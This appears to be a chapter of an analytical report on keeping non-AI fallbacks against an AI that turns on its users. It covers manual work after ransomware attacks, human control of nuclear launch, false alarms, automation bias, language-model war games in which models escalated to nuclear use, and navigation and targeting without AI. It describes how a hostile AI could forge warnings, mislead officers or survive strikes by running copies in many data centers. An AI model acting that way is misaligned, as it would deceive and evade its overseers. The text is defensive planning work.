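An extrusion plant makes aluminum parts to order. Workers heat a cylinder of aluminum and push it through a die, a disc with a shaped hole. At the plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, where BloombergQuint found the worst damage, software kept track of more than 50,000 dies and showed workers which one to use. After the attack, the plant still had its dies, but nobody knew what to make.

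An order fits easily on a sheet of paper, since identifying one die out of 50,000 takes little information. But Cressona's orders were on servers that the staff could no longer reach, so they called customers and asked them to text their orders or send them to personal email accounts. The plant manager set up old computers from storage to print the orders, bought nearly all the printers and paper at a local Staples, and had salespeople carry the sheets to the factory floor.

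Hydro's building systems unit probably needed more information for each sale. Its technical staff in Britain drew plans with pencil and ruler and faxed them or sent photographs by WhatsApp, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. Many customers seem to have waited. The unit sold 22,000 tonnes in the next quarter, up from 20,000 a year earlier, according to Hydro's *Second quarter 2019 Report* (2019), although the company had just acquired two businesses in that segment.

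The smelters are weaker evidence for manual work than their output suggests. Torstein Gimnes Are, the company's head of information security, said that most factories could keep running because their production equipment had no direct connection to the office network. So the smelters probably lost their planning and ordering systems but kept the computers that control the cells. Norwegian rules require a similar separation for hydropower, and the company's power stations escaped the attack. Giving an AI defender access to both networks would remove that protection.

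### Check-in at Brussels Airport, September 2025

Late on Friday, September 19, 2025, a ransomware attack disabled MUSE, check-in and boarding software that Collins Aerospace supplies to many airports. Bloomberg's *Europe Air Travel Snarls Continue After Cyberattack* (2025) reports that kiosks and bag-drop machines stopped, and that airports in Berlin, London and Brussels began processing passengers by hand. Brussels was flying again on Saturday, so the switch to manual processing took hours.

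| Day | Departures that airlines cancelled at Brussels |
| --- | --- |
| Saturday | 25 of 234 (11%) |
| Sunday | 50 of 257 (19%) |
| Monday | 40 of 276 (14%) |
| Tuesday | 9% |
| Wednesday | 6% |

The weekend figures and the last two percentages come from Travel Tomorrow, and Monday's from The Brussels Times' *Cyberattack at Brussels Airport* (2025). Retained capacity over the weekend was about 0.85, measured in flights, but that understates the disruption to passengers. On Sunday, 86% of flights left between 15 minutes and four hours late, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Disruption continues at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports after cyber-attack* (2025).

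Checking in a passenger takes little information, and airlines usually keep passenger lists in their own reservation systems, but there aren't enough staff to do it all by hand. If an agent needs three minutes per passenger, a full 180-seat flight takes nine hours of work, and 250 such flights would take about 280 eight-hour shifts. Cancellations at Brussels continued for nine days, until September 28, but the airport quickly brought in alternative systems (The Brussels Times, *Brussels Airport registers passenger growth despite cyber attack*, 2025), so those nine days don't show how long agents could have kept going by hand.

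Dublin, Heathrow and Berlin had no major cancellations from the same failure, according to Travel Extra's *Brussels Airport requests airlines to cancel half their flights* (2025). Berlin asked passengers to check in online or use self-service. Such alternatives may explain part of the difference from Brussels, but they help only if the same attack does not disable them.

### Printed orders and people who remember

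One of Norsk Hydro's extrusion businesses had a tube plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, where the sales manager distrusted the IT system. Every Monday morning he printed all the orders and put them in a ring binder. The attack came early on a Tuesday. Molland said that the factory ran more or less as normal, while staff elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for customer details that somebody might have printed.

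The binder existed because of a habit, unlike Maersk's server in Ghana, though the timing was lucky. If orders arrive steadily and each takes 20 days to fill, a day-old printout lacks 5% of the open orders, and a six-day-old one lacks 30%. Other records stay useful longer. In Hamburg, staff relied on a list of 16,000 spare parts they had printed months earlier. A company should therefore print its orders daily, but can print its parts list once or twice a year.

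Old records can also be good enough for a while. Two days before payday in Brazil, Norsk Hydro copied the previous month's paychecks for 5,000 employees and removed those who had left. Its chief information officer, Jo De Vliegher, estimated that the result was about 90% accurate.

Paper also cannot run malicious code, which helps when the attacker may still be present. The intruders had been in Norsk Hydro's network since December, so any full backup from the three months before the attack might have contained something they left behind. The orders in the binder would still have been wrong if somebody had altered them before the sales manager printed them.

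Records were not enough to run some equipment, which had become so automated that no current employee had ever operated it by hand. Retired workers came back to offer their knowledge, and other retirees helped print and sort orders at Magnor, in Norway. Newspapers wrote that pensioners had saved the company. Molland would not go that far, but he concluded that the factories had removed "a few too many buttons" and should put some manual controls back.

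The manual work also depended on goodwill. De Vliegher said that employees had worked overtime and weekends without complaint, and that such an attack would be "lethal" to a company whose employees were unwilling to do so. These willing employees kept going for six to eight weeks, but a workforce that expected the emergency to last a year might behave differently.

Much of this improvisation relied on other companies' computers. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) describes how executives wrote warning signs by hand, photographed them and texted them to plant managers, whose staff had local shops print them. Employees also used WhatsApp, Facebook and personal email. These outside services still worked, as fuel supplies and roads did for the repair crews in Ukraine. In a correlated failure that took those services down too, Lichtervelde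 could still have worked from its binder, but Cressona would have had trouble finding out what its customers wanted.

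## Nuclear launch reserved to humans

As far as the public record shows, no nuclear-armed state has ever let a machine decide whether to launch, and since 2022 several have promised not to give that decision to AI. If they keep that promise, an AI that turned on its users could not fire a nuclear weapon by itself, even if it controlled many other systems. But the people who decide depend on machines for nearly everything they know about an incoming attack.

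### From warning to launch

Public sources describe the American procedure in the most detail. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within about a minute of launch, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Officers want both detections because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. If the attack may be real, they bring the president and senior advisers into a conference call. A military aide who stays nearby carries a briefcase containing descriptions of the president's options. Only the president has the authority to order a launch, and no law requires the defense secretary or anyone else to agree.

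A nuclear launch requires people to act at the top, middle and bottom of the chain of command. The president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries. A command center then sends a short coded message to the crews, who check it against codes they keep under lock. In the control center for a group of land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys together. On a submarine, several crew members must act.

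A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 15 or less. If a president wants to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them, the time left for thinking is roughly:

time to decide = flight time − time to detect, assess and brief − time to send the order and launch

Suppose the briefing and everything before it take 10 minutes, and the order and launch take another 10. The president then has 10 minutes to decide if the missile came from another continent, and no time if it came from the nearby submarine. These figures are illustrative, but public estimates of the decision time also tend to be under 10 minutes. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes.

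### Two plans for the death of the leaders

Britain keeps handwritten orders on its nuclear missile submarines in case an attack kills everyone who can order a launch. At least one of these submarines is always at sea. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters, one for each submarine, telling the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The letter stays in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the options include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the choice to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command.

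These letters of last resort need no working network, and no AI system can alter ink on paper from a distance. Even so, the commander must first conclude that Britain's government is gone. Hennessy described a series of checks, reportedly including whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. A silent radio can have many causes, so much depends on the commander's judgment. The arrangement also works only because a British crew can launch without a code from London, so Britain relies heavily on its crews' discipline. The prime minister also has to decide in peacetime, without knowing who will have attacked or why.

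The Soviet Union automated part of the same task with a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. David Hoffman described it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on Valery Yarynich, a retired officer who had worked on it:

1. In a crisis, the leaders switched the system on.
2. It looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, ground shock and radiation, and checked whether it could still reach the military command.
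3. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. If those officers decided to launch, special rockets would fly over the country and radio the order to the missiles below.

Soviet planners had considered leaving out the duty officers but, according to Hoffman, decided against it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said Perimeter still existed and was on duty. Russia has not disclosed how much of the system has changed since.

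Both designs leave the last step to a person. In Britain a person also judges whether the government has been destroyed, whereas Perimeter automates that judgment and gives the officers in the bunker little other information. Yarynich nevertheless thought Perimeter made war less likely, because leaders who were sure of retaliation after their deaths had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Automation late in the process could therefore give people more time at the start. But Britain gets the same benefit from a letter and a submarine that is hard to find, without trusting sensors to recognize a nuclear war.

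### What has to hold

Reserving the launch decision to humans blocks an AI defector only if five things are true:

1. A launch needs a human act.
2. Nobody can forge that act.
3. The human has sound information.
4. Nobody steers the human's judgment.
5. Every nuclear-armed state keeps the rule.

The evidence that a nuclear launch requires a human act is good for the United States and Britain, where former officers and official documents agree on the main steps. It is weaker for Russia, where it rests largely on the accounts of retired insiders, and weaker still for North Korea.

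Forging a launch order looks difficult because crews check orders against codes that they physically hold, so a convincing imitation of the president's voice would not be enough. Old equipment has helped too. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits American federal agencies, criticized the Pentagon for running part of its nuclear command network on a 1970s computer that used 8-inch floppy disks. Such a computer is hard to maintain but also hard to reach from outside. The United States has since replaced the disks and is now modernizing much of the network with equipment that depends on more software. AI systems may write some of that software, in which case the network would no longer be AI-free in origin, meaning designed, built and documented without AI.

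Governments have disclosed breaks in the nuclear chain of command. In October 2010, for example, crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for about 45 minutes because of faulty hardware. No forged launch order is publicly known, though a government that had received one would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warning systems have told people several times that an attack was under way when it was not.

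On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, and at other command posts showed a large Soviet strike because data from a simulated attack had entered the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no attack, and the alarm ended within minutes.

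On June 3, 1980, screens again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. As before, the sensors had detected nothing. A 46-cent chip in a communications device had failed and was inserting 2s where there should have been zeros.

The Soviet alarm came on September 26, 1983, during a tense period soon after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. New satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command center, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. He later said he had never been completely sure the alarm was false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the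 glow of rocket engines. Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, contrary to what popular retellings sometimes suggest, but his report helped keep the alarm from going further.

In all three cases people had a second source to check and some reason to doubt the first. To see how much the second source matters, suppose that in a given hour of a crisis the chance of a real attack is one in a million, and that a sensor never misses an attack but gives a false alarm once in 10,000 hours.

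| What raises the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in an hour | Chance that the attack is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1 in 10,000 | about 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 99% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | about 1 in 100,000 | about 9% |

In the last row, the warning has a 91% chance of being false, but a leader who believed that the sensors were independent would be almost certain that the attack was real. An AI system that combines satellite and radar data into one assessment could create this kind of shared fault. To avoid it, officers would need to see each sensor's data separately, without any AI system filtering it. That part of the warning chain would then be AI-free in information, meaning that it acts only on information that no AI system has produced, selected or altered.

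The three alarms were accidents, and accidental errors often look odd. It made little sense for an attack to use only five missiles, or for missile counts to differ between screens. An AI defector trying to make a false warning convincing would have no reason to leave such clues. So although the record from 1979 to 1983 is good evidence that people can catch a machine's accidental errors, it gives little reason to think they could catch deliberate deception.

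### AI in the warning room

Military officials have said openly that they want AI to help with warning and advice. General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve its decision-making by processing information faster, but that it must never make the decisions. China's military also wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

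Liao warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions belong to people. He also thought researchers had produced too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, while the rest had only their instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event that needed a response, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the instruments plainly contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

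The students were novices with nothing at stake, but soldiers have made similar mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aviators. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned in training to trust the software.

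In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI were somewhat wary of it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with more knowledge did so less. Training officers in how AI systems fail could therefore reduce over-reliance. But nobody has run such an experiment on a head of state with a few minutes to decide, who may have practiced the launch procedure only once or twice.

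Petrov doubted his satellites partly because they were new and he knew their faults. An officer who had watched an AI warning system perform perfectly for ten years would have far less reason to doubt it, but a good record cannot show that the system is loyal. If the system could also argue with the officer, perhaps very persuasively, independent judgment would be even harder.

### Language models in nuclear war games

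Researchers have had language models play national leaders to test whether an AI system would recommend restraint if a leader asked it for advice.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional countries, all controlled by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models through each of three scenarios ten times. One scenario began peacefully, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

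All five models escalated, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and they tended to build up arms even in the peaceful scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare. They came most often from GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the safety training given to products, and its outputs included justifications such as "We have it! Let's use it." The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old.

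In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model announced the action it planned to take and then chose an action, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender, through conventional fighting and limited nuclear strikes, to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents that could make an action more severe than the model had chosen.

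In 21 games and 329 turns, the result was as follows:

- At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the kind meant for a battlefield, in 95% of the games, or 20 of the 21.
- All-out nuclear attacks happened but were rare.
- No model ever surrendered or gave its opponent what it wanted. At most, a model that was losing reduced the violence.
- GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

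These figures are unreliable as forecasts for several reasons. Twenty-one games between three models is a small sample. Because the escalation ladder had many nuclear rungs, the models may have treated nuclear use as an expected part of the game. They may also have treated the exercise as fiction, where restraint is less dramatic. People, too, use nuclear weapons more freely in games than leaders have in real conflicts. A fair test would put people and models in the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) did this with 214 national security experts and a fictional clash between the United States and China. The models behaved broadly like the experts but differed in important ways, and their choices depended on how the researchers set up the simulated discussion.

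No state is known to have given a language model authority to launch, so neither Rivera's study nor Payne's describes a situation that now exists. They are more informative about using models as advisers. The most troubling result is the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2, because a president facing a missile attack would consult an adviser under that kind of deadline. That result comes from one model in a handful of games, so anyone planning to use such an adviser would want to test the effect directly.

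### What nuclear states have promised

The commitments below differ in what they cover and how binding they are. The two texts from 2022 are the American Nuclear Posture Review and a joint paper that France, Britain and the United States submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The wording for November 2024 comes from the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and the American law is the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The sources for the later entries are the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

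| Date | Who | Wording | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | United States | a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | policy, which a later president can change |
| 2022 | Britain and France, with the United States | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | policy |
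| November 2024 | United States and China | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | political statement, not a treaty |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" | law, but as a statement of policy with no penalty |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | not binding |
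| October 2026 | India | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | speech at the UN |
| November 2026 | United States and China | AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | spoken, as one American official recounted it |

Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States and China had never made such a statement, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the point. But the statement covers only the decision itself. A leader who ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would not have violated it. The American, British and French policies also cover "informing" the decision, but even they might permit an AI system to write the warning assessment,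 as long as an officer approved it.

The General Assembly's resolution is broader: it demands human control over the whole command system, including any parts that use AI. It urges nuclear states to publish doctrines under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and warns that AI could leave people with less time to respond. Mexico proposed the resolution, and a committee approved it by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1, 2025, by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the nine votes against included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favor.

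Three of the states that voted against the resolution had already promised human control, so opposing the resolution did not necessarily mean opposing that principle. The United States had also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, which it saw as a step toward a "global governance regime." The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote on nuclear command as consistent with that outlook. Still, the vote shows that the nuclear states would not accept even a nonbinding rule from the Assembly.

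Russia has made the weakest commitment of the three largest nuclear powers. The resolution takes note of statements by China, the United States, France and Britain, but none by Russia. Russia's published nuclear doctrine gives the launch decision to the president but does not mention AI. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

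Among the smaller nuclear states, Pakistan gives the decision to a committee under its prime minister, and Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea is the most worrying case because a law it passed in 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatically" may mean only that officers have standing orders to launch, much as a British letter of last resort might instruct a commander to retaliate, but the text doesn't rule out a launch by machine.

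In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel may prove more useful than another declaration, because a government that lost control of an AI system could use it to warn the other side before the consequences began to look like an attack.

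Bessent was also the source for what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that November. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how it would work. China's state news agency, quoted by Rediff, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI "under human control". The agreement extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it gives the governments little to hold each other to because it is unwritten and their accounts of it differ.

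Verification is a problem for all of these commitments. Inspectors can count missile silos but cannot easily check what software runs in another country's bunker. An AI that turned on its users would need only one state to break the rule. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states had a 95% chance of keeping it, independently of the others, the chance that all nine would keep it would be 0.95^9, or about 63%. The real chances are unknown, and they are probably not independent, because a state that uses AI to speed up its launches gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

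### What human-only authority costs

Deciding slowly is dangerous for a state that believes it must launch before enemy missiles arrive. The best argument for using AI in warning systems is that a faster assessment gives the leader more time to decide. If an AI system cut the assessment from 10 minutes to 5, the president in the earlier example would have 15 minutes to decide instead of 10. Whether the extra five minutes are worth the risk of a false or manipulated assessment depends on whether officers would use some of that time to check the raw data.

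States can also gain time by giving up the option of launching on warning. A submarine at sea can probably survive a first strike, so its government could wait hours or days to learn who had attacked. Since 1998, India has promoted a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert, according to News India Times. The usual objection is that an enemy might destroy weapons before a state could use them to retaliate. This objection is strongest for states that keep most of their weapons in fixed silos or have few submarines.

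Reserving the decision to a few people also makes those people targets. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower addressed this by authorizing certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Like the British letters, this required no AI, but it meant more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

Reserving launch decisions to humans leaves the risk of human error. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them, as an attacking fighter might. A reliable machine adviser could have prevented those deaths if the crew had listened to it. For nuclear weapons, the risk of human error must be weighed against the risk that one hostile or faulty AI system causes a war, and there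 is no past experience to use in estimating the second risk.

An individual leader may also be drunk, ill or reckless. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. A rule that a human must decide does not address this problem, but requiring a second official's agreement would help.

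### Deterring an opponent without territory

Nuclear weapons deter a government by threatening its cities, its armed forces and its leaders. An AI defector might have none of these. Its copies could be running in data centers in many countries, including the country that made the threat. Suppose that it had copies in 40 data centers and could carry on from any one of them. Even if each strike had a 95% chance of success, the chance of destroying all 40 would be 0.95^40, or about 13%. The strikes would also kill many of the people whom the arsenal is supposed to protect, and would probably provoke the other countries that had been hit. (Nuclear bursts at high altitude, which would damage electronics over a wide area, have been proposed as an alternative.)

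An AI defector that wanted to survive would need electricity, replacement chips and, for at least some years, human workers. It would lose all three in a large nuclear war, so it might avoid provoking one. But a threat to destroy power stations and factories that people also depend on is hard to believe, particularly from a democracy threatening its own territory. The threat also would not deter a defector that did not care about its survival.

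Nuclear weapons can still deter a government that uses AI systems to attack its neighbors, because that government has a capital and a population to lose. If an AI system turns on its users and has no government behind it, the main benefit of reserving launch to humans is that the system cannot use the arsenal to coerce or kill people. Stopping it would take other means, such as cutting off power and communications to its data centers, and using conventional forces that can reach the ones it defends.

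## Navigation and weapons that work without AI

Conventional forces attacking a defended data center would need to know their own position and the target's, and then hit the target. They now rely mostly on satellites and software to do this, and increasingly on AI. The US Navy once gave up an older method of finding position, navigation by the stars, and has spent years regaining the skill.

### Navigating by the stars

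A navigator with a sextant measures the angle between a star and the horizon. A printed almanac gives the point on Earth directly beneath that star at that moment, and the angle gives the ship's distance from that point, so the ship is somewhere on a large circle around it. A second star gives a second circle, and the ship is at one of the two places where the circles cross. An error of one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree, moves a circle by one nautical mile. Near the equator, a clock that is four seconds wrong causes the same error.

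The Naval Academy in Annapolis cut its full course in celestial navigation in 1998, when GPS could already place a ship within feet, according to Military Times (2015). The Academy dropped the remaining lessons in 2006, according to Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015), and the fleet ended its own training the same year. Ships' navigators began learning the subject again in 2011. The Academy brought it back in 2015, but only as three hours of theory without a sextant, too little for a ship to rely on as a backup if its officers had no other training. Officers at the Navy's school in Newport, Rhode Island, were getting 26 hours that included sextant practice, according to Ocean Navigator.

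The Navy gave several reasons for returning to celestial navigation. An Academy instructor said computers had left sailors with "no backup" and mentioned the risk of cyberattacks. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that a Navy spokeswoman said such fears had played no part, though another instructor cited them to his class. Arneson thought ordinary breakdowns were more likely than an attack. A sextant works after either one if the sky is clear.

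A skilled navigator can find a ship's position to within about 1.5 miles, by one instructor's estimate, or several miles, by another's. That accuracy is good enough in mid-ocean. From a bridge 15 meters above the water, the horizon is about eight nautical miles away, so the crew of a ship 1.5 miles off course will still sight the coast they were heading for. The same accuracy is far too crude for steering through a harbor channel or aiming a missile.

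Near land, crews can check their position against landmarks. In 2013 the minesweeper USS *Guardian* ran onto a reef near the Philippines, partly because a digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place. According to a Navy report quoted by HeraldNet, the navigators relied "exclusively on electronic fixes derived from GPS" and failed to heed lighthouses. The system gave no warning of the error, and a sextant would probably not have exposed it, because the fault was in the chart.

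The Navy could rebuild its skill in celestial navigation partly because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and one of the instructors there shared his materials with Annapolis. A private foundation that kept in touch with people who could teach the subject had disbanded in 2002 because, according to its founder, the old navigators had all died.

The Navy now trains its navigators more thoroughly. The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* reports that the course for future ships' navigators grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven, and that ships must now practice celestial navigation whenever they cross open ocean. The course supervisor says that graduates brag about "navigating 3,000 miles with no GPS". He has an interest in praising the course, but regular practice at sea is much better evidence of a working fallback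 than a syllabus that includes celestial navigation.

### Guided shells under jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself with conventional software and no AI. The crew enters the target's coordinates before firing. In flight, the shell estimates its position from its own motion and uses GPS to correct the estimate, as Kyiv Post explains. Jamming can drown out the GPS signal or replace it with a false one.

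Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said in his statement to Congress that the share of Excalibur shells hitting their targets in Ukraine fell from 70% to 6% after six weeks, as Russian forces adapted their jamming (Patt, 2024, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*). He credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute in London. But when Patt spoke at the hearing, he said the fall took "a matter of a few months", according to Defense One (2024).

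Ukraine's military made its own assessments by watching where shells landed. They put Excalibur's success rate at over 50% in early 2023 and under 10% some months later, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. The assessments included the caveats that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many impacts went unobserved. So the collapse is well supported, but the 6% figure is imprecise. Two artillery commanders said that Ukraine stopped using the weapons because of the problem, according to The Japan Times (2024). According to the Ukrainian assessments, crews had largely given up on Excalibur anyway because it took so long to program.

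To see what such a fall means for supplies, let *p* be the chance that one round hits. The chance that *n* rounds all miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a commander wants a chance *P* of at least one hit, the number of rounds is

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. For a 90% chance of a hit, the results are:

| Chance that one round hits | Rounds needed |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 2 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
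| 6% | 38 |

The formula assumes that each round's success is independent of the others, which jamming can easily make false. Suppose Excalibur still hits 70% of the time where there is no jammer and never hits where there is one. An average of 6% would then mean that only about 9% of the targets were free of jamming. Against the other 91%, a crew would miss with all 38 rounds and with any more it fired, so it would need a different weapon.

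Some other weapons resisted jamming better. Nearly 90% of the GBU-39 small bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets, according to the same assessments. Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile, could also withstand jamming because it has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Neither weapon needs AI to steer. In January 2024 Ukraine's command also asked its supporters for M26 rockets, which scatter bomblets over a wide area and have no guidance system to jam. Such bomblets often fail to explode and can kill civilians years later, a serious objection to using them on one's own territory.

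The jammers belonged to a human army, and Russia took weeks or months to adapt. An AI defector might adapt faster, especially if it had access to the weapon's design.

### How many simple shells

Suppose an army attacks 100 targets a day for a month. It needs 6,000 guided rounds if they work 70% of the time, and 114,000 if they work 6% of the time. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US Army set a goal of making 100,000 155 mm shells a month, and in 2025 it was still well short of that. Even at the full rate, new production could not have supplied the larger number. It is harder to say whether stored shells could, because armies rarely publish how many they hold.

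An unguided shell's chance of success depends on how widely the shells scatter and how close one has to land. If the scatter is the same in every direction, the number of shells needed grows roughly with the square of the typical miss distance, so a crew that halves its scatter needs about a quarter as many. An observer who can see the impacts and correct the aim may therefore save more shells than a factory can add to the supply. The observer needs binoculars and a way to talk to the gun crew, such as a field telephone.

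Relying on simple shells also means moving more weight. A 155 mm shell weighs about 45 kilograms, so 38 weigh 1.7 tonnes, compared with 90 kilograms for two. Trucks have to carry the difference, and the gun has to stay in place longer to fire them all, which gives an enemy more time to find it. A stockpile of simple shells is a usable fallback only if the army also keeps the trucks, spare barrels and trained crews.

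### What AI adds to targeting

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI system for finding and choosing targets. It gathers satellite images, drone video and other data on one map, marks possible targets, and passes proposed strikes along the chain of command for approval. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The best-known measure of Maven's effect comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In exercises, about 20 staff from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. The Army's next aim was to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target.

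The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 with them, the journalist Katrina Manson says in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). But after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). By then, the limit was probably something other than Maven's speed, such as the supply of aircraft, bombs or worthwhile targets.

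If the old staff were still there and their limit was about 100 targets a day, going back to people would leave the military with roughly 20% to 33% of its later pace in Iran. If only the 20 people in the new cell remained, and each worked at the 2003 rate, they would manage about 1% of the old cell's output.

A return to human staffing would therefore require hundreds or thousands of trained analysts and the tools analysts used before Maven. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Somebody would have to keep those systems running, or build simpler ones, and train people on them every year.

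The military could need fewer people if it kept the map and removed only the AI. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it. Conventional software can put radar tracks, photographs and reports on one screen without recognizing anything in them. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS attributed a tenfold gain to image recognition and a further fivefold gain to language models, which suggests that the AI matters a great deal. But nobody has published a test of Maven with its AI switched off, and the result would be the most useful number for planning this fallback. The Pentagon had a practical reason to run such a test in 2026, when it moved to drop its only supplier of language models from the system.

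Having a human approve targets does not by itself preserve the skill of finding them. Manson describes an artillery targeter who began as a skeptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had chosen them. He would be poorly prepared to find targets without the machine and unlikely to notice if it began choosing them for its own purposes.

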